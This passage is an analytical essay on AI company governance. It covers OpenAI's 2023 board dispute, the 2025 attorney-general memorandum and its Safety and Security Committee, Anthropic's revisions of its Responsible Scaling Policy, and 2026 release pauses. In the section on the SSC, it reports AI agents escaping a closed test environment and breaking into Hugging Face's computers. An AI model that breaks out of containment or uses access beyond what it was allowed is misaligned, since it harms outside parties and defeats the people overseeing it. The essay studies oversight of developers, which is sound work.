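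Much evidence supports the modest conclusion. WilmerHale found that the directors had rushed, without giving key people notice, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way. Nadella, whose company could have refused to hire the staff, said he never got a specific explanation.

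Murati should have been the board's easiest ally, because she thought Altman had deceived her and she had supplied most of the evidence against him. Yet she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and backed his return because she feared the company was falling apart. Without her support, the directors had little reason to expect that they could win over employees who had seen no evidence.

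The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he believed Altman would “find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear”. Consulting Microsoft or senior staff might have given Altman time to rally his supporters or change the board. This is the best argument for the pessimistic view, because it suggests that the preparation a board needs may also alert the person it wants to remove. But the risk of alerting Altman mostly explains why the directors kept quiet before the dismissal. It is a weaker excuse for having so little to tell people afterwards, when he already knew.

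The board also didn't need everyone to stay. In 2019 OpenAI's business had about 100 employees. If half of the 770 employees had remained in 2023, the company would still have been almost four times as large as in 2019, though it would have lost many of its best researchers. The board's vague accusation against a popular chief executive united the staff, who might have split if it had presented specific, well-checked evidence.

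OpenAI's growth since then may have made a mass departure harder to arrange. Ortutay and O'Brien put the company's value at $852 billion in May 2026, about ten times the figure in the 2023 share sale. If the cost of hiring the staff had risen in proportion, Microsoft would have needed about $250 billion, which very few companies could pay. But employees with more valuable shares have a stronger reason to oppose a board that puts those shares at risk, and they can do so without leaving.

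The events of 2023 suggest that a board will probably lose if nearly all its staff oppose it and have an attractive place to go. They do not show that a board's decision will always unite the staff against it, or that a rival will always be ready to hire them.

A later conflict could help show whether the board failed in 2023 because it was badly prepared or because no such board can work. The test would require a board with the same legal powers, first-hand evidence, a successor who was ready to stay, and a computing supplier that had promised to keep serving the company. The board would have to overrule a chief executive on something that mattered to both sides and publish its reasons. If the decision still stood six months later and the company could still do its work, the claim that no such board can work would be false. If most of the staff read the evidence and still threatened to leave,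 and the directors gave in, bad preparation would be a much less convincing explanation for the 2023 failure.

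## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions set by two attorneys general

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had the legal right to do so but few allies outside OpenAI. Their successors have more outside support. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on the condition that its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept certain powers over the business. Both are their state's chief legal officer and are elected by voters, so OpenAI can't appoint or dismiss them.

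### What an outside enforcer changes

An outside enforcer is someone not appointed by the company who can compel it to keep a check. Tern Labs had no such enforcer when its founder abolished the committee of outside scientists. If Tern had agreed with its state's attorney general not to abolish the committee without that official's written consent, the founder would have had to persuade someone with no stake in the release that the committee was doing harm.

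Officials often have only a right to advance notice. Suppose Tern must give 21 days' notice before abolishing the committee, during which the attorney general can ask a court to save it. In the earlier example, a rival had launched a product, the committee was blocking Tern's model for 20 weeks, and each week of earlier release was worth $10 million. After the notice period, 17 weeks remain, worth $170 million. Abolishing the committee still costs the founder $60 million, whether or not a court steps in. If p is the chance that a court stops the founder, the expected gain is $170 million × (1 − p), which is less than $60 million when p is above about 65%. Notice therefore protects the committee only if the founder thinks a successful lawsuit is likely.

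### The plan for a separate charity

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a business whose investors could earn only a capped return. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to remove the cap, turn the business into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control over it, including its say over which models the business released. In exchange, the nonprofit would have received shares that made it very rich, and it would have pursued separate charitable projects in areas such as science and education. OpenAI's leaders argued that they needed the change to attract more investment.

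A nonprofit's directors must use what it owns for its stated purpose, so they have less freedom to sell control of a company than stockholders, who can usually sell to anyone who offers a good price. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means “all of humanity”. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 after news of OpenAI's restructuring plans. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After both officials pressed the company, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

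Bonta and OpenAI then signed a memorandum of understanding, dated October 27, 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* acknowledges that the company made several changes because of the talks and says the changes improved the company.

This is good evidence that an outside enforcer can save a check that a developer's leaders want to drop. The attorneys general may not deserve all the credit, and their share is hard to judge, since Elon Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and former employees had criticised the plan. But the attorneys general could offer OpenAI something it wanted, a promise not to object.

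The conditions did not preserve the cap on investors' returns. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the final restructuring “a substantial improvement” on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### The Foundation's control over directors

The California Department of Justice (2025) set out its conditions in the memorandum. A special class of shares, Class N common stock, gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the business's directors and the power to remove them.

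The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to give any other stock a vote on directors. Without these restrictions, managers and investors could weaken the Foundation's rights by creating new votes for someone else, even if the rights themselves didn't change.

The Foundation has control only while it holds the Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up that stock, and the attorney general has no veto over the decision. The memorandum therefore protects the Foundation's control better against other people than against the Foundation's own directors.

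### Safety decisions without regard to profit

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests, but the charter of OpenAI's business allows its directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In a progress report, Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this duty the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained.

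The duty gives a cautious director a strong defence. If the board holds back a model worth billions of dollars, stockholders have little basis to complain that it neglected their returns, because the charter requires the board to ignore those returns.

It is less useful against a director who wants to hurry. Such a director can argue, perhaps sincerely, that the mission requires a quick release, because the model would help people or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. The prospect of profit may influence that judgement without anyone mentioning it, and this would be hard to prove in court.

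Someone also has to decide which questions are about safety and security. Decisions about how much computing power to use for tests and when to start the next training run affect both safety and profit. If managers treat them as business questions, the directors can weigh stockholders' returns and the SSC may never see them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security."

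### The committee that can halt a release

The SSC can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This makes it a more direct check than Anthropic's Trust, which has to work through the directors it elects.

The memorandum also called for a contract between the Foundation and the business that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. This right could matter more than the power to halt, which only works if the committee notices a problem in time. A company that needs approval has to bring the decision to the committee and wait. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

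The SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the business. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has held the position since before the restructuring. He can attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive on safety and security. This lets him compare what managers tell the board with what they tell the SSC, but it would not reveal a problem that managers kept from both.

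The memorandum bars only the SSC's chair from the business's board, so the committee's other members may sit on it. It also lets the Foundation's board replace Kolter, as long as his successor meets the same condition.

### What the attorneys general get to know

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the business's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give notice before any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

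California's attorney general can meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and senior managers of the business every quarter. OpenAI has agreed to help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice.

These rights are better suited to a planned change in OpenAI's structure than to a dispute over a model. OpenAI does not have to tell either official when the SSC and the managers disagree about a release, and the next quarterly meeting might come weeks after the model is public.

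### Amendment, duration and breach

The memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI cannot cancel it alone, even with the support of every director and stockholder. It ends only if the attorney general and the Foundation both agree in writing. Tern's founder would have needed similar consent under the imagined agreement.

Individual conditions are less secure. The memorandum has no clause on amendments, so changing its text presumably takes both parties' agreement, but some of its conditions allow OpenAI's structure to change without an amendment. For example, the Foundation can give up its Class N stock. The conditions on the SSC are harder to interpret. One sentence provides that the SSC “has and will continue to have” the power to halt releases, but the next requires the Foundation to give notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, which implies that the Foundation can make such changes.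 An attorney general could argue that the power to halt releases must remain whatever else changes, while OpenAI could argue that notice is enough. No court is known to have settled the question.

The directors' duty to consider only the mission raises a similar problem. Repealing it does not require 21 days' notice unless the repeal also counts as a change to the mission or to the Foundation's rights. But OpenAI agreed that the charter would contain this duty, so an attorney general would have a good argument that repealing it broke the agreement.

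The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Bonta reserved his other legal rights, and his promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, so he might have to sue the nonprofit for failing to make the business comply. Members of the public could report a breach to him but would probably have no right to enforce the memorandum.

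### The first year

By October 28, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had to have a second director who did not sit on the business's board. On September 9, it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also advises the US government on AI, and agreed that in that job he would stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

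Christiano is a non-voting observer on the business's board, so he can hear its discussions. He has no duty to its stockholders because he is not one of its directors. His position is less secure than Kolter's, since the memorandum guarantees Kolter, as chair, a right to observe but does not mention one for Christiano.

Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition that two of the Foundation's directors not serve on the business's board. California's wording is slightly different. It refers to “at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director”, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would “transition” to serving only the Foundation. On a strict reading, one of the directors in office in 2025 should have left the business's board. However, the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, and neither attorney general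 is known to have objected.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The Foundation thus chose someone who had publicly criticised the industry and was likely to do so again. Christiano also asked the world to judge developers by results that outsiders can verify. The SSC is difficult to judge this way because so little of its work is public.

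Shortly before this appointment, the coalition Not For Private Gain published a progress report that assessed each condition. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it gave OpenAI credit on several points. The table shows its verdicts on the conditions most relevant to safety.

| Condition | Verdict in September 2026 | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
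| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The charter contains the duty, but safety incidents raised doubts about whether directors follow it |
| SSC has a right of approval by contract | Presumed compliant | The contract is private |
| SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified about delays |
| Chair sits only on the Foundation's board | Presumed compliant | Kolter remains chair |
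| Second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Christiano joined on September 9 |
| Business supplies staff and resources to the Foundation | Potentially noncompliant | No staff are known to work on overseeing the business |
| Business reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined | The first report was due around late October, and it is unconfirmed whether it has appeared |
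| Leaders meet the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | The meetings are private |

“Presumed” here often means that nobody outside had evidence either way. OpenAI is not known to have answered the update point by point.

The lack of staff is probably the most serious practical problem. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and most of the hires it has announced work on grants or general operations. Under the memorandum, the business has to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides how much if the two disagree. The Foundation can therefore insist on getting analysts for the SSC. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not ask for many. He testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that “ensures safety”, and called the Foundation a “grantmaking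 organization”.

### Whether the SSC has stopped anything

The SSC is publicly known to have delayed models, but not to have permanently blocked one. Kolter testified at Musk's trial on May 12, 2026, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had led to delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback.

This is the best evidence that the SSC does more than approve what managers want. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. The testimony would fit either a week's delay to finish paperwork or three months spent fixing a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may accept the SSC's authority, or the SSC may have asked only for delays that managers would tolerate, much as Lohmann's central banker gives way before the government has a reason to dismiss them.

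Nobody is known to have credited the SSC with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision “seemingly unilateral” on the company's part.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack. The SSC's right of approval might have covered the decision to keep testing, but that depends on the terms of a contract that has not been published.

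Managers had several chances to consult the SSC. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events largely from OpenAI's own accounts. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings before the attack. OpenAI later said the SSC would oversee its investigation, but by then the SSC could only examine what had gone wrong.

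### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the business's board, which weakens the Foundation's power to remove the business's directors. If the SSC halted a model and those directors resisted, the Foundation could replace them by a majority vote, which takes six votes if all eleven Foundation directors take part. Kolter and Christiano, the two who aren't on the business's board, would need four more votes, all from members of the board they wanted to overrule.

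OpenAI says the boards overlap partly “to avoid fragmented governance”. This reason has some merit, because a separate board that knew the company only through reports would be easier to mislead, and two hostile boards could make the company hard to run. But Kolter and Christiano can follow the business as observers without joining its board. The Foundation could give more of its directors the same role, which would keep them informed without making them responsible for the business's returns.

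The memorandum deals with the conflict mainly through training. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties, which the business's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide. A majority of the business's directors must also be independent, but the business's board decides who qualifies. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026 and run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. This gives the Foundation a reason to want more directors like Christiano, although none of it proves that a director has put money before safety.

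### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena in late September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he accused the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations.

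OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

The case is only indirect evidence that the memorandum works. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which the department could also use against a company that had never signed a memorandum. It is unconfirmed whether the complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke the memorandum.

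Bonta sued the Foundation as well as the business, so the Foundation, which is supposed to supervise OpenAI, may have to answer in court for what the business did. If directors expect similar lawsuits, they have a stronger reason to ask about failed tests early.

### How far elected officials can protect a check

An attorney general has many responsibilities besides overseeing one AI company, and few government lawyers can judge whether a new model was tested adequately. Eight lawyers besides Bonta appear on the complaint against OpenAI, a substantial team for one case but a small one for supervising a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense helps with changes to OpenAI's structure, but it would do more for safety if it also covered disputes about models.

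A newly elected attorney general could agree to end the memorandum, or leave it in force and never act on it. Officials also have interests besides safety. The memorandum begins with several statements about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition keeps both headquarters in the state. An attorney general who worries that OpenAI might leave may hesitate to press it hard. Delaware's attorney general can act separately, which gives some protection if California's attorney general loses interest.

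Lévesque (2026), a law professor, doubts that any of these structures matters much. *Public Good or Private Gain?* argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all put their financial interests first when these conflict with their missions. OpenAI's restructuring partly supports this, since the company removed the cap on investors' returns. But the company also wanted to end the nonprofit's control and was unable to.

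The Foundation's control would matter little if its directors never intended to use it. An attorney general can require OpenAI to keep the SSC's power to halt a release, but has no vote on whether to use it. Nor could a court order have made most of OpenAI's staff stay in 2023. Still, even an unused power can have some effect, because managers who know that the SSC can refuse a model may fix its problems before they present it. Outsiders would then see only a routine approval.

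The strongest argument for the arrangement is that OpenAI's directors and stockholders can no longer remove every safeguard by agreeing among themselves. If they repealed the duty to put the mission first on safety, a public official could take them to court, and they could not replace that official with someone more accommodating. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable public enforcer. The arrangement protects best against open changes to OpenAI's legal documents, which a lawyer can identify and a judge can reverse, and much less against a committee that asks too few questions.

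OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public could test this protection soon. Not For Private Gain cites a report that the company told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the listing. If the Foundation wants to give up a material part of its Class N rights to satisfy new investors, it will have to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents, which would leave time to negotiate or go to court before the change goes ahead.

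## Safety policies that the company itself can rewrite

An AI developer writes its own scaling policy, and its board or chief executive can usually rewrite it. Most of the safety rules that developers publish have no enforcer like California's attorney general, who could take OpenAI to court if it broke its agreement with the state.

A scaling policy is therefore a revisable commitment, a public statement of what someone will do, which they remain free to change. A promise to another person is harder to escape. Suppose Tern Labs promises a hospital that it will not launch a model until an outside laboratory has tested it. Tern could break the promise, but only the hospital could release Tern from it. If Tern instead publishes the same rule on its website and adds that its board may amend it, the board can remove the rule without breaking a promise.

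A company's safety commitments can change what it does even if it can rewrite them. Staff make plans based on them, outsiders can compare the company's actions with what it wrote, and the company may lose some trust if it weakens one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build powerful models faster than it could protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

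The same document allowed Anthropic's board to change the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic expected most changes to be “incremental”, but could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an “extreme emergency”, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It ruled out ordinary competition as a reason, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

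Later versions were more flexible. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it did this to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, but it also shows how easily a company can extend a deadline it has missed.

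Anthropic also widened the exception for competition. Under a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

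Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025. Its main change was to relax the ASL-3 security standard by excluding more kinds of insider, such as employees working for a foreign state, from the thieves Anthropic had to stop. Anthropic needed nobody else's consent for this change, and made it in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model and had to meet the standard. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users, not from a few employees who might steal a model.

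| Version | Rule on pausing | Who can change the policy | When the public sees a change | The Trust's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Board approves | Before it takes effect | Anthropic consults it on changes and sends it test results |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same principle, with temporary safeguards allowed and an exception for rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Before it takes effect | Anthropic consults it on changes and sends it safety reports |
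| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals | Same | On or before the day it takes effect | As before, and must approve some risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same, but Anthropic “would strongly consider pausing” in other cases | Same | Same | As before, and can demand outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Trust has gained some powers under the policy but has never had a veto over changes to it. The public has never been guaranteed a period of notice before changes, and since version 3.0 Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. Large changes have been slower in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, began pushing for it a year before Anthropic adopted it.

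### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the company's general promise to pause. It kept existing safeguards but split the plans for more dangerous models into a list of what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do and a list of what it thinks every developer should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its own commitments differ most for a model that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced state attackers could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and public reports, but it does not promise to wait until it can make that argument.

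Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building models as capable as this one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation exists, often with little information about its rivals.

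The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls “nonbinding but publicly-declared.” The company grades its own progress. One goal was to automate the search for weaknesses in its protections against biological and chemical weapons, and to do this at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. A specific target with a deadline and a comparison is more useful than a vague promise to improve, but the company chose the target and judged the result. A later goal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is to propose policies on how fast AI research should go.

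Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and then send it to the board and the Trust. But if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

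This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model. It covers arguments that depend on rivals, which are the ones most likely to tempt a company in a race, and the trustees are well placed to judge them because they hold no shares. But managers will probably be the first to judge how much their case depends on rivals. The board also needs only to consult the Trust before removing this check. The trustees' best protection against that is their power to replace directors.

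Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. They have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time.

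Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a less obvious kind of change by redefining when AI has automated research. One test is whether AI progress has reached twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose that models used to improve ninefold a year, but human researchers are running out of ideas and could now manage only threefold on their own. If AI tools keep progress at ninefold, they have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold improvement also make ninefold. This does not count under the new definition, because overall progress is no faster than before.

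Anthropic's definition of the threshold is defensible, because the company wants to detect when AI progress starts to accelerate itself. But compulsory outside review and both promises to delay depend on this threshold. A company can therefore weaken a rule by redefining the event that triggers it, without changing the rule itself.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete risk reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Staff who see the complete reports are among the few people who can tell whether the public versions are misleading.

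### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite has five steps:

1. The danger to society depends on what all AI developers do, not just one.
2. If one careful developer pauses, others may carry on with weaker safeguards.
3. The developer that pauses will fall behind, and so lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. The developers with the weakest safeguards will then set the pace.
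5. A pause by one careful developer could therefore make the world less safe, so it should not promise to pause whatever its rivals do.

Each developer controls its own share of the danger, even though the total depends on all of them. Suppose rivals' models create a 2% risk of catastrophe and a careful developer's next model would add one percentage point. If that developer pauses, it removes that point. The pause increases the total risk only if losing the developer's research and influence raises the risk from rivals above 3%. That could happen, but the claim needs evidence of how much the developer's presence improves what others do.

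Whether rivals would carry on depends on who they are and how far behind they are. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared “has not yet arisen”. The damage to a developer that pauses also depends on how long it waits. It probably wouldn't lose its best researchers in a few weeks, but it might in two years. A company that has planned its finances for a pause can wait longer, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer contains the 2023 promise to plan for one in this way. Anthropic's large commitments to pay for computing power also make a long wait harder.

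A more serious problem is that any developer can use this argument. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, each can conclude that it must keep going, and none will pause even if all three would prefer to stop together. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safeguards partly addresses this, but it requires the companies to know a good deal about one another.

Even if all the premises are true, they justify only a conditional promise, which version 2.2 had already adopted. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it might need were more than any single company could achieve, since the research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard of security against state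 hackers “currently not possible”.

Karnofsky also argued, as Williams and Freund summarise in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that a company has a reason not to admit a model is dangerous if admitting it would force a pause. This is probably the best argument against the old policy, because it explains how a strict rule can make the company's own safety reports less honest. But it is also an argument for letting someone else decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic removed the forced pause but left that decision mostly to its own managers.

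### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics objected more to how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy than to the new one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were “very clear” and that the critic could not have read the policy. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on such statements when deciding whether to support the company.

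Hubinger replied that he had meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker commitment than other employees did. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but that its new commitments “still have some heft”.

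The documents partly support both sides. When Anthropic announced the first policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. It also called its commitments a "current best guess" and explained how the board could change them. Careful readers would have known that the policy could change, but they had good reason to expect small corrections or a loosening in an emergency, and version 3.0 was neither. Anthropic followed its published procedure but gave up the commitment that many people thought the procedure protected.

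Anthropic's leaders could propose changes to its safety policy, and its own board could approve them. Some employees called the policy a mast, like the one Ulysses was tied to, which described their intentions, or perhaps their hopes, more accurately than the company's rules. Ulysses had a crew that would refuse to untie him, and Anthropic had no equivalent.

Habryka and Mowshowitz both think it was better for Anthropic to drop an unworkable promise openly than to keep pretending. They still want the company to lose some trust for it. Mowshowitz concludes that from now on “there are no commitments, only statements of intent.” If many people agree with him, Anthropic's next promise will restrain it less, because a company loses little by revising a promise that nobody believed.

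Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were more favourable. On balance they preferred an honest policy with more public reporting to a strict one that the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for rivals had made the promise conditional. They were “rather negative” at first, mainly because losing the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report admitting high risk would attract much less attention.

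They worried that the new reports still leave Anthropic “grading its own homework”, and that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the reporting. They also suggested some easy improvements, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. Anthropic could later remove these too, but each would give someone other than the chief executive a reason to ask questions.

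### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower its own required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with a dangerous level of ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

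These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's current policy, under which a company with no clear lead can go ahead without proof that a rival is reckless. The requirement to announce the change is especially useful because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has made the announcement. But being safer than a careless rival is a low standard. If the rival's safeguards score three out of ten and OpenAI's score eight, OpenAI could drop to four and still be safer.

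The chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, would also apply the exception and control the rule, unless the board stepped in. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release is more secure because it does not depend on the framework.

### Restraint in 2026

AI companies held back several products in 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair important systems first. The thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this restriction, because none of them covered hacking.

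Anthropic went further on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, version 3.4 was still the latest (Anthropic, 2026). The company had announced a pause nine months after dropping its promise to pause, but it had not restored that promise.

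In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are “willing (or required)” to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Suppose two companies each delay a model by three months. At one, the founder thinks the model is too dangerous to sell. At the other, the founder badly wants to sell it, but a committee that the founder cannot remove refuses. Customers see the same delay, but only the second company has shown that its check works.

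The companies in the 2026 examples look like the first company, since there is no public sign that their leaders tried to release a model and failed. If so, the gain from overriding a check is zero or negative in the model of removal costs, and even a worthless check would survive.

A company's willingness to hold back a dangerous model is still valuable. It protects the public whatever the company's reason, and a company that has paused once may find it easier to do so again. These decisions also weaken the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. But that willingness can disappear when a rival catches up or a new chief executive takes over, and the company doesn't need anyone else's agreement to change its policy.

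How much restraint reveals about a company also depends on its financial cost. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the pause. If investors thought the pause was good for business, it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act when safety was expensive. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, but this pause began only a few days ago and cannot yet meet that test. It also covers only general release, while the 2023 promise covered training as well.

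### What state laws add

Two American states have passed laws that partly govern scaling policies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

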